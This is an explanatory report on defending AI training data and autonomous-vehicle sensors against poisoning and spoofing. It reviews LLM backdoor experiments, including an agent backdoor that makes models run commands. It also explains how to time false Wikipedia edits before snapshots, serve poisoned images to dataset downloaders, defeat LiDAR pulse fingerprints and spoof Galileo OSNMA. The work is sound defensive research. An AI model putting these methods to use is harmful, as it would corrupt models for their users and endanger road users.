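The failure of 250 documents does not contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Running a command is a more specific behaviour than producing gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after several rounds of clean training. We can't tell from Hu and colleagues' experiment which difference caused the failure.

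The style of the documents also had a large effect. When poisoned documents in another style made up the same share of the data, the figure was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. A threshold therefore applies to a particular attack, and better-written documents might lower it.

The number of documents also didn't predict success consistently. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each of these rates also came from a single run. When the team repeated the 0.1% test three times on the largest model, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so random variation could account for much of the difference.

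### Two ways to read the evidence

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as datasets grow. A larger dataset includes more pages that an attacker could write or alter, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays almost the same. If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on 26 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000016% of its data. Nobody has tested this, but experiments so far give no reason to expect that more clean data alone would prevent a simple backdoor.

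*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that the models learned only to produce gibberish and that the largest was much smaller than today's leading models. The result therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not put their models through realistic safety training and that more complex behaviour might need more examples.

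Strong evidence shows that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the dataset for simple backdoors, since this held across a wide range of dataset sizes and in both original training and fine-tuning. The evidence that a few hundred documents are enough for any backdoor is much weaker. In the agent experiment, the most direct test of that idea here, 250 documents were not enough.

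That failure is only weak reassurance for the developer of a large model. With the natural trigger and 0.1% poisoned data, the 32-attempt rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. If this trend continues, poisoning a leading model might take far fewer than 500,000 documents. Otherwise, an outsider would have a hard time supplying enough. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment has a 0.13% chance of getting into the training data, so getting 500,000 comments in would mean targeting about 385 million pages.

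The delivery company has less evidence to rely on, because these experiments used text and still images, not LiDAR scans or driving video. It should not treat 250 or 1,000 false recordings as a safe limit. It also should not assume that recording more ordinary journeys will dilute a false pattern, especially if the pattern is rare and always appears with the same wrong label.

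## Making collection times and signals hard to predict

An attacker who knows when and how a system will read its data only needs to control that data for a moment. A false sentence on Wikipedia might last five minutes before an editor removes it, which is long enough if the program copying the site reaches the article in that time. A laser pulse lasts a few nanoseconds, but an attacker who knows when a delivery vehicle's LiDAR will fire can use one to create a false point at a chosen distance. An attacker who can't predict the moment has to keep the false data in place for longer, which takes more effort and gives people more time to notice.

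### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Carlini and colleagues call the attack on snapshots frontrunning, because the attacker makes a false edit just before a program copies the article. When they studied it in 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. The whole job took nearly a day.

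The programs ran at about the same speed every time, and Wikimedia published live statistics showing when each snapshot began. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach article i:

t(i) = t(0) + [t(i, previous) − t(0, previous)]

Here t(0) is the start of the current snapshot, and the terms in brackets are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 7:20, and the current one begins at 2:00, the program should reach the article at about 9:20.

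Wikimedia didn't publish the time each article was copied, but the researchers could estimate it from the edit histories. If a snapshot includes an edit made to an article at 7:05 but not one made at 9:30, the program copied the article between those times. If the snapshot also lacks a 7:40 edit to an article further along in the same block, the program had copied both articles by 7:40. Many such comparisons produced estimates that were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within about 30 minutes of the times the researchers later estimated for it.

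The attacker has to make the edit shortly before the program reaches the article, because an editor may undo an edit made too early, and one made too late would miss the snapshot. The team examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Combining this with the timing errors, the team estimated that an attacker could get a false edit into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles.

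This estimate may be too low because it assumes one attempt per article, counts an edit as too late unless it came before the earliest time the program could have copied the page, and relies on reversion records, which omit falsehoods that nobody noticed. But it also uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight, and ignores the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from altering hundreds of thousands of articles. No one tested the attack by making false edits. The 6.5% is best read as the rough chance that one well-timed edit would succeed, and an attacker interested in a few particular articles could try again at the next snapshot.

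Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets. The estimates for 35 of them ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were higher than the English figure. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages with little other text. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia.

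### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order. If copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, a false edit made at an arbitrary time is present for about a tenth of the period in which the program might arrive. The share of articles protected is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This leaves about 10% exposed. That figure is not comparable with the 6.5% estimated without any defence, because the 6.5% is a lower limit that reflects the researchers' own timing errors. An attacker who knew the exact minute of copying could succeed far more often than that, and copying in random order would keep the attacker from knowing it.

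How long a bad edit lasts also varies widely around the 2.5-hour average. Of the bad edits they catch, editors undo about half within five minutes. An edit that lasts five minutes has only about a 0.3% chance of being there when a program that visits pages in random order reaches it, while one that lasts all day will almost certainly be collected. The attacker can also use many accounts to restore the false text each time someone removes it, and the 90% figure assumes that they don't.

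The other defence is to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By the team's figures, editors remove 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The corrections should come only from trusted editors, since an attacker could otherwise use the hold to delete accurate text.

A hold works even if the attacker knows the exact copying time, so it is the stronger of the two defences. A day's delay matters little when the text is going into a model that takes months to develop. But both defences depend on somebody noticing the false edit, so they work less well for rarely visited articles, languages with few editors, and small changes that look right to a human reader.

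### How Wikimedia exports its articles now

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. The foundation has since changed how it produces its exports, mainly to make them more reliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on the foundation's public work tracker, records a January 2026 decision to publish a new kind of export alongside the old one and drop the mid-month run.

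The new exports come from an internal table that holds the revisions of every page, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Wikimedia updates this table daily. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports that in an August 2025 check, about 99.6% of changes reached the table within 24 hours. The formula for predicting when a program would reach each article probably doesn't apply to these exports, because no program has to work through the articles on the live site.

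Even so, the new exports aren't safe from frontrunning. If an export includes every article as it stood at one cut-off time, an attacker needs to know only that time. The date is still easy to predict. In *SQL metadata files problem*, The Anome reported missing database files and was told that Wikimedia still produced them, but only on the 1st of the month. One export a month gives an attacker fewer chances than two, but a false edit that gets in stays in the latest export for longer.

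Part of the old system also remains. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text exports as deprecated and recommends the new ones, but an engineer said in the January task that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles", which contains the article text, from the old system. Someone training a language model is quite likely to want that file. The engineers' discussions of the change don't mention random order or a hold for review, so a developer should assume that neither is in place.

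A developer can apply a hold without waiting for Wikimedia, because the new history export includes old versions of each page. For example, they could take each article as it stood a week before the export and skip any version that editors reverted during that week. However, The Anome, who runs a Wikipedia bot, complained that the full exports contain terabytes of text and were impossible to handle. A large AI company could handle that much text.

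Some large companies may not use the public exports. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are partners of Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which supplies regularly updated copies and individual articles on request. The 6.5% estimate does not apply to text collected this way. A company that keeps its copy up to date will pick up false edits quickly, but also the corrections, as long as it applies them before training.

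### Random pulse timing in LiDAR

To draw a false car in a LiDAR scan, an attacker has to know when each pulse will leave the sensor. Many newer LiDARs vary this timing at random, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other. If a sensor shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point aimed at one distance can land anywhere along a 15-metre stretch. Points meant to form the back of a van would be scattered over more than the length of the van.

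Sato and colleagues recommend random timing for all future LiDARs because it adds little delay and sends out no extra light, so it doesn't increase the risk to people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range. They rate it highly against attacks that create false objects and attacks that hide real ones, but in their simulations a flood of pulses still made a vehicle with a randomly timed Robosense LiDAR hit the car in front.

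### Pulse fingerprints and why floods can match them

A LiDAR with pulse fingerprints varies the gap between two pulses and accepts an echo only if it has the same gap.

A flood of pulses can defeat a randomly chosen gap because it contains many gaps at once. Suppose the sensor accepts any gap within 10 nanoseconds of the one it chose, which makes the acceptance window 20 nanoseconds wide. An attacker who fires every 200 nanoseconds produces pairs of pulses 200, 400 and 600 nanoseconds apart, and so on. A randomly chosen gap will be close enough to one of these about 10% of the time. If the attacker fires every 20 nanoseconds, every possible gap is within 10 nanoseconds of a match, so the fingerprint gives no protection. The attacker doesn't need to predict the gap, just as someone who restores a false Wikipedia edit all day doesn't need to know when a program will copy the page.

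Practical limits on the laser make very fast firing difficult, but the adaptive attack on moving vehicles partly overcame them by firing only when the LiDAR was scanning the target.

A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match by chance. However, eye-safety rules limit how much laser light a sensor may emit in a given time. A sensor that uses N pulses for each measurement has to make each one N times weaker, and Sato and colleagues estimate that this divides its range by roughly √N. Using two pulses instead of one would cut a 200-metre range to about 140 metres, and using four would cut it to 100. They suggest looking for codes that need few pulses, or using wavelengths that are less harmful to the eye.

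### A chip that also varies the strength of its pulses

One way to get a more complicated fingerprint from two pulses is to vary their strength as well as the gap between them. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, described a LiDAR chip designed for this. For each measurement k, the sensor chooses a random gap Δt_k and a random ratio r_k between the strengths of the two pulses. It measures the gap Δt and the ratio r in the light that comes back, and accepts the pair only if

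|Δt − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r − r_k| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the tolerances for the gap and the ratio.

The rule uses a ratio because an echo's absolute strength depends on what the pulse hits. A dark coat reflects much less light than a white van. But both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object less than a millionth of a second apart, so they weaken by the same factor. If the sensor sends pulses with strengths in the ratio 5:3, the echoes should come back at 5:3 too, unless the light is strong enough to overload the receiver. A flood of equally strong pulses has a ratio of 1:1, so the sensor would reject it even when the gap matches.

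Measuring an echo's strength normally requires a power-hungry converter that runs constantly, even though useful echoes arrive less than 1% of the time. The chip switches its converter on only around the peak of a pulse, which cuts the converter's power use by 99%. The saving matters because a defence that drains the battery or overheats the sensor is unlikely to reach a commercial product.

Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea with a pedestrian 40 metres from the sensor. With no attack, every measurement was correct. When attack pulses flooded the sensor, none were correct without the new check and 73% were correct with it. The pedestrian disappeared from the unprotected point cloud but remained visible in the protected one. This is better than detecting the attack afterwards in software, which can raise an alarm but can't recover an echo the sensor never recorded.

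The experiment did not test the complete defence, though. The team scanned the scene twice, with the laser at two strengths, then applied the check to the saved data. The chip has not yet sent randomly varied pairs and checked them itself in real time. All the tests took place indoors. The prototype could reliably detect dark surfaces only up to 50 metres away, which the team attributes to an inefficient optical part.

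The team also tested only the original high-frequency removal attack, not the adaptive attack that had defeated earlier fingerprints. An attacker who knew about the new check could vary the strength of the flood. If each false pair with the right gap had a 10% chance of also having an acceptable ratio, and one listening period contained 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This assumes that the pairs are independent and that the sensor accepts any match. Those assumptions may be wrong for the real chip, but the estimate shows why someone should test a flood of varying strength. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would preserve both the gap and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relaying requires a separate defence.

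For the delivery company, the chip is a promising design to ask suppliers about, but not yet something to rely on.

### Other regularities an attacker can use

Developers often filter web text with tools that anyone can download. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run these tools while writing the text to be planted. The attacker can then privately check whether a passage would survive and rewrite it if not. The team estimates that 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the training data, but this figure doesn't account for text rewritten to pass the filters, so a careful attacker might do better. A developer can make the attacker's checks less reliable by adding a private filter or choosing at random among the pages that pass.

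The software that downloads image datasets is also easy to recognise. When Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and logged the visits, 77% of the traffic carried the same browser description, an old version of Firefox, which is written into the code of a popular dataset downloader. Someone who owned such a domain could send a false picture to the downloader and a harmless one to anyone who checked the address in an ordinary browser. A developer can guard against this by downloading a random sample again, from a different network and with a different browser description, and comparing the results.

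Randomness helps most when an attacker has control only briefly. Unpredictable download times would not help against someone who buys an expired domain, because the buyer controls the domain continuously.

Fixed retraining dates help attackers in the same way as fixed snapshot dates. Suppose the delivery company retrains its model on the first of every month, using recordings from the week before. An attacker who spoofs its sensors during that week can affect the whole dataset. If the company instead draws the same number of recordings at random from the past 26 weeks, one week of spoofing affects about 4% of them. This reduces the number of false recordings as well as their share, which matters because simple backdoors seem to depend on the number. An attacker could still spoof the sensors for the full six months, but would have to avoid detection throughout.

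Varying the vehicle's routes and delivery times offers limited protection, because an attacker can order a parcel to bring the vehicle past a certain bend on a certain evening.

### What to keep secret

A defence based on randomness should still work when the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nonaka and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker may know that a LiDAR sensor varies the strength of its pulses and the gap between them, but can't predict the values for the next measurement.

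The method would not stay secret for long. Manufacturers' data sheets omitted how much the LiDARs varied their timing, so Sato and colleagues measured it with a light detector and an oscilloscope. Anyone who can buy the sensor can do the same. If the defence depends on a secret design, one measurement can break it for every vehicle with that sensor, whereas a leaked random value helps an attacker only until the next pulse.

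Ordinary random number generators are often too predictable. Many follow a simple formula, so someone who has seen enough of their output can calculate the rest. A LiDAR reveals its timing with every pulse, which gives an attacker plenty of output to study, so the manufacturer should use a generator designed for cryptography. Wikimedia would also have to avoid publishing live progress reports on individual articles during a randomly ordered snapshot, since they would reveal which articles were still to come.

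Secrecy can make research and accident investigation harder. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment needs the same data, and an investigator needs to know why a vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian. Publishing or logging the random values after use usually solves this. The delivery vehicle can record the gap it chose for each measurement, but it shouldn't record the generator's internal state, which could reveal future gaps.

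A snapshot's publisher can also let outsiders check that the order was random. Before copying starts, the publisher would choose a long random number that determines the order and publish the number's cryptographic hash. Afterwards it would publish the number itself. Anyone could then recompute the hash and the order to confirm that the publisher hadn't changed the number. If the publisher also combined the number with a public random value that nobody controls, such as a later lottery draw, it couldn't choose a number that produces a convenient order.

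Filters are a harder case because a developer uses the same ones for months, so publishing them after one crawl may still help an attacker with the next. If every developer kept its filters private, it would be harder for attackers to rehearse, but also for independent researchers to find out that a filter doesn't work. Graf and colleagues, for example, could measure how many planted comments survive only because the makers of Dolma 3 had released their filters. A reasonable compromise is to publish the main filters and their measured error rates, keep the random selection and a few additional checks private, and give outside testers access to the private parts under an agreement.

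## Verifying where data came from

Random timing makes false data harder to plant, but it doesn't show where a particular file came from. A provenance record can, if it forms an unbroken chain. Someone has to identify the source, record when the data arrived and every later change, and sign the record. Software then has to check the data against the record before anyone uses the data. If a developer signs a web page a year after downloading it, the signature doesn't show what happened to the file during that year.

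A record can support three different claims about data. Origin means that a particular person, organisation or device produced the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since a certain point. Truth means that the data match the world. For example, a provenance record can establish the origin and integrity of a newspaper page that gives the wrong date for an election.

### How a hash reveals a changed file

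SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A small change in the file produces a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An attacker therefore can't adjust a false file little by little until its hash matches the original's. Finding a match by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

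The check has four steps:

1. The publisher computes the hash h = H(x) of the original file x and publishes h.
2. A user downloads a file x′, which may or may not be the original.
3. The user computes H(x′).
4. If H(x′) = h, the user keeps the file. If not, someone has changed it.

The user also needs a trustworthy copy of the hash h. If the publisher puts h on the same website as the file, anyone who breaks into the site can replace both.

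### How a signature ties a record to a key

A digital signature lets the user detect a replaced hash. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a related public key, which anyone can have. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. To sign a record with hash h, the signer computes

s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can then check that sᵉ mod n equals h.

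For example, if n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and a record's hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The user computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If someone alters the record and its hash becomes 5, the check fails.

Anyone could work out d in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real systems use values of n with more than 600 digits and add padding to the hash. A large enough quantum computer could still factor such numbers, so NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied agencies, recommends signature methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

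A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the record. To link the key to a name, the user needs a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation the user already trusts. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything. Jang (2025) notes in *Signing Right Away* that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' image authentication systems. The owner of a stolen key has to revoke its certificate, which helps only if users' software checks for revoked certificates.

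A developer can cover many documents with one signature. They hash each document, keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, and sign that hash. For two billion web pages, this takes 31 rounds of pairing. To check one page, a user needs only 31 other hashes (about a kilobyte of data) and the signature.

A similar method protects a history of changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

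### What exact matching costs

Hashes are the main defence against split-view poisoning through expired domains. The maintainers of six at-risk datasets added SHA-256 hashes after a warning from Carlini and colleagues, who also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but this check protects only users who turn it on.

Checking images against their original hashes discards usable data because it also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions (CC-3M). In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images and leave a third of the original dataset. Most of the 1.8 million changed images are probably harmless, since websites often resize or crop pictures, save them in another format or replace them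 with sharper copies.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture, such as resizing. A simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. A resized copy produces nearly the same bits, so the software that checks the hash accepts any picture that differs by only a few bits. But many unrelated pictures also fall within that tolerance. An attacker can run the same software and subtly change a harmful picture until the software accepts it. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, although they didn't test the hashes on a dataset.

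A developer could still use perceptual hashes to decide which mismatches to inspect first. Where storage and copyright law allow, the developer can avoid the problem by keeping a private copy of the original images.

The publisher has to calculate the hashes from the original files. Hashes calculated years later, from whatever the listed addresses then contain, would certify any replacement images an attacker had already put there. Users also have to trust that the publisher's captions are accurate and that everyone receives the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording addresses, captions and hashes in a public log, similar to the logs that help expose fraudulent website certificates, so that a publisher who gave one user a different list would risk discovery.

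For a broad web crawl, a hash can show only that a page hasn't changed since the crawler saved it.

### Signed messages from Galileo satellites

Galileo's satellites use cryptography to protect the navigation messages they broadcast, which contain their orbits and clock corrections. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Because the messages have few spare bits, the satellites attach a short message authentication code, calculated from the message and a secret key, instead of a full digital signature.

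A receiver needs the same key to check the code, but anyone who has the key can also forge messages. Galileo gets around this by releasing each key late. In the standard case, the steps are:

1. The satellite sends its navigation message in one 30-second block.
2. It sends the authentication code in the next block.
3. It releases the key in the block after that.
4. The receiver calculates the code itself and compares the two.

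Anyone could use the key to forge messages once it is public, so the receiver must reject any message that arrives after the key's release. It must also confirm that the key came from Galileo. The operator generates the keys in a chain, where each key is the hash of the one generated before it, Kᵢ = H(Kᵢ₊₁). It signs the last key, K₀, and releases the others in reverse order. A receiver can check a new key by hashing it until it reaches an older key it trusts. An attacker can't work out the next key from the released ones because that would require inverting the hash function.

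The method relies on the receiver's own clock. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, the clock must be accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who can both tamper with that clock and send false signals can make old keys appear current, so that forged messages pass the check. The attacks fooled two commercial receivers and two based on open-source software. The delivery company should ask where its receivers get the time when they start up, and whether that source is authenticated.

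OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. A tachograph records driving times, and a driver may have a reason to falsify its position. Many other receivers need only a software update to use OSNMA, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026).

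The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. It also doesn't guarantee that a receiver's calculated position is authentic. A self-driving vehicle can use a failed OSNMA check as a warning, but it shouldn't steer by a position just because the check succeeded.

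### Why genuine satellite signals can still mislead

OSNMA authenticates the contents of the signals but not their arrival times, so it doesn't stop an attacker from rebroadcasting genuine signals picked up elsewhere.

In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, who work for a company that makes receivers, report testing this with an OSNMA receiver in a moving van at an outdoor trial in Norway in September 2023. The receiver detected messages with invented contents, but when the attackers rebroadcast real signals, it reported the messages as authentic while calculating a false position. A more capable attacker can choose the false position by combining genuine messages with altered signal timing.

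OSNMA does make this harder. IALA, an international organisation for marine navigation aids, points out that OSNMA makes the signals unpredictable, so an attacker has to wait for the real message before copying it. The copy always arrives slightly late. Pirsiavash and colleagues estimate that a receiver with a good clock might detect the delay if it exceeds a few milliseconds. The ordinary OSNMA clock check wouldn't detect such a short delay, because it allows errors of at least 30 seconds.

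The same team found that OSNMA was available 99.87% of the time on an open rooftop in Calgary, but less than 79% of the time among the tall buildings downtown. In the remaining downtown cases, the receiver hadn't collected enough data to perform the check. A delivery vehicle's software therefore has to distinguish a message it couldn't check from one that failed the check. It can keep using the last authenticated message, since the contents stay useful for hours.

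Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will also check the signal used to measure distance. The satellites encrypt a signal on a separate frequency, E6. The receiver records short samples of it and downloads encrypted reference copies. Once Galileo releases the relevant OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts a reference copy and checks whether it matches the sample at the expected time. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began in December 2025 and nearly all the satellites were due to encrypt the signal by the end of 2026. The service was still under development in August 2026, according to *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator built because researchers had little access to the real signals. Even when the service works, it will confirm a signal only after the vehicle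 has received it, so the vehicle will still need a way to react to spoofing immediately.

### Signed camera images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for recording the history of images, video, audio and documents. C2PA (2025) calls the record a Content Credential. When a camera takes a picture, it hashes the image, puts the hash in a record with statements about the device and the time, and signs the record. Editing software can add a new signed record that refers to the old one. A viewer's software checks the hash and the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an organisation on C2PA's list.

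If someone photographs a screen showing a fake picture, all these checks succeed, because the camera took the photograph and nobody has changed it since. The delivery vehicle has the same problem when its camera records a fake road sign on a digital billboard.

Software can look for signs that a picture shows a screen, such as wavy interference patterns, blurred edges and uneven light. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), a study of how to stop people from forwarding photographs of private images, reports 98.89% accuracy for such software on its own test set. If the error rate were the same on ordinary photographs, the software would wrongly flag about 11,000 in every million. It had more difficulty with high-quality modern displays, and the study left testing against deliberate evasion for later work. This kind of software also wouldn't help against a scene staged with real objects.

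A flaw in a camera can also let someone put a valid signature on an image the camera never took. In 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended its certificate service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this only stopped new users from getting certificates, and existing users could continue signing. Nikon then revoked all its certificates, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

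Revocation didn't solve the problem either. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature on a fake Nikon image as valid months later. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect viewers' privacy.

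The team found several other weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, which is supposed to prove when someone signed the image. This matters for revocation too, because the timestamp separates signatures made before a key was stolen from those made afterwards.
- The standard lets a camera leave some parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with the GPS location, and the researchers inserted a false one without the checking tool noticing.
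- Some credentials stop working too soon. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. In its security guidance, C2PA says that users can check credentials indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate expires.

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their demonstrations on real products support this warning well. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

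A self-driving vehicle also needs to protect images on their way from the camera to the computer. Jang explains that the standard connection, common in phones as well as cars, has no encryption or authentication, so someone with access to the wiring can feed in a false video. The industry's newer MIPI Camera Security Framework lets the camera attach an authentication code to its data. The camera can also include a frame counter in the code, which lets the computer reject replayed frames. The code protects against tampering inside the vehicle, but it can't detect a projector at the roadside, because the false light enters through the lens before the camera calculates the code. A LiDAR that signs its data has the same limitation, so it also needs pulse fingerprints to check the light itself.

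### Official guidance on AI data

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages US federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

Much of the advice follows from how hashes and signatures work. The owner of a dataset should sign the original, and anyone who changes it should sign the new version. A permanently cropped or resized image should become a new entry in the database, with a note of the change. The database should be a signed log that lets people add entries but not secretly alter old ones. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.

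Under the guidance, developers should also have suppliers certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. This helps establish who is responsible, but it is weak evidence of safety because a supplier can honestly certify a dataset containing poisoned data that nobody has found.

For web crawls, the agencies recommend trusting information only when many sites agree, for example by using an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker then has to control more sites. But the Pravda network already republishes the same propaganda across many sites, so a developer would need to count independent owners instead of web addresses. Developers following the rule would also discard accurate information that only one site publishes. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly to avoid it for now. That is sensible advice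 for a company choosing a dataset for a small project, but it is hard to follow for a developer whose language model depends on the open web.

The guidance's recommendation to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples needs updating, because doing so did not prevent the simple backdoor in later experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Standards and a minimum record

Several standards give provenance records a common format. PROV, published by the web standards organisation W3C in 2013, describes which people and processes produced a piece of data. Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets, includes a field for a file's SHA-256 hash. C2PA suggests using its credentials to check training data. The NSA guidance also recommends them but warns that they can't establish whether content is "true".

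A record in any format should contain enough information to repeat the checks later. The following tables list a suggested minimum for each of the two examples.

**One training document**

| What to record | Example | Claim it helps support |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address, site owner if known, and name of the crawl or snapshot | Origin |
| Time of collection | Date and time, and the version of the download program | Origin |
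| Hash of the original file | SHA-256, calculated on arrival | Integrity |
| Labels or captions | The text, and who supplied it | Origin |
| Each change | Program and version, time, and hashes before and after | Integrity |
| Signatures | The collector's, and that of anyone who made a change | Origin and integrity |
| Independent support | Other sources that confirm the main claims, if anyone checked | Truth |

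**One sensor reading**

| What to record | Example | Claim it helps support |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Serial number, software version and calibration | Origin |
| Time and counter | Time of measurement, source of the clock, and frame number | Origin and integrity |
| Authentication code | Calculated by the sensor from the raw reading, time and counter | Origin and integrity |
| Result of signal checks | OSNMA passed, failed or unavailable; LiDAR fingerprint matched or not | Origin of the signal |
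| Each change | Filtering or compression, with the software version and hashes | Integrity |
| Signature | The vehicle's, covering a batch of readings | Origin and integrity |
| Agreement with other sensors | Radar also detected an object at this distance | Truth |

The vehicle should save the result of each check with the reading, because it can't repeat some checks later. For example, the recorded position alone doesn't show whether OSNMA was available at the time.

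A file with no provenance record may still be genuine. C2PA acknowledges that anyone can remove a credential from a file, and most web pages never had one. A language model developer who accepted only signed documents would lose nearly all of the web. The delivery company has more control over its own recordings, so it can reasonably refuse to train on any that arrive without a valid signature.

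## Checking whether data are plausible

Validation software compares a document or sensor reading with the laws of physics, earlier data or other sources, and rejects or flags whatever doesn't fit. It is used because hashes and signatures can't show that the content is true. Validation doesn't require the cooperation of whoever produced the data, so it also works on laser echoes and web pages that nobody has signed.

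### Checks on sensor readings

| Check | Example of what it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | A van that laser pulses seem to pass through | A mirror image, which consists of real echoes |
| Agreement over time | A car that appears in a single scan | A false car that moves smoothly |
| Agreement between sensors | LiDAR points on a road that looks empty to the camera | False points in line with a real car |
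| Agreement with a map | A stop sign in the middle of a motorway | A false parked car, since maps don't list parked cars |
| Agreement with other vehicles | An obstacle where another vehicle reports empty road | A real car reported slightly out of place |

A vehicle can't reject every reading that fails one of these checks. Yahia and colleagues point out that comparing cameras with LiDAR exposes spoofing only if the two rarely disagree for reasons other than an attack. On an unlit road, a LiDAR may detect a dark car that the camera misses, and a vehicle that relied only on the camera would hit it.

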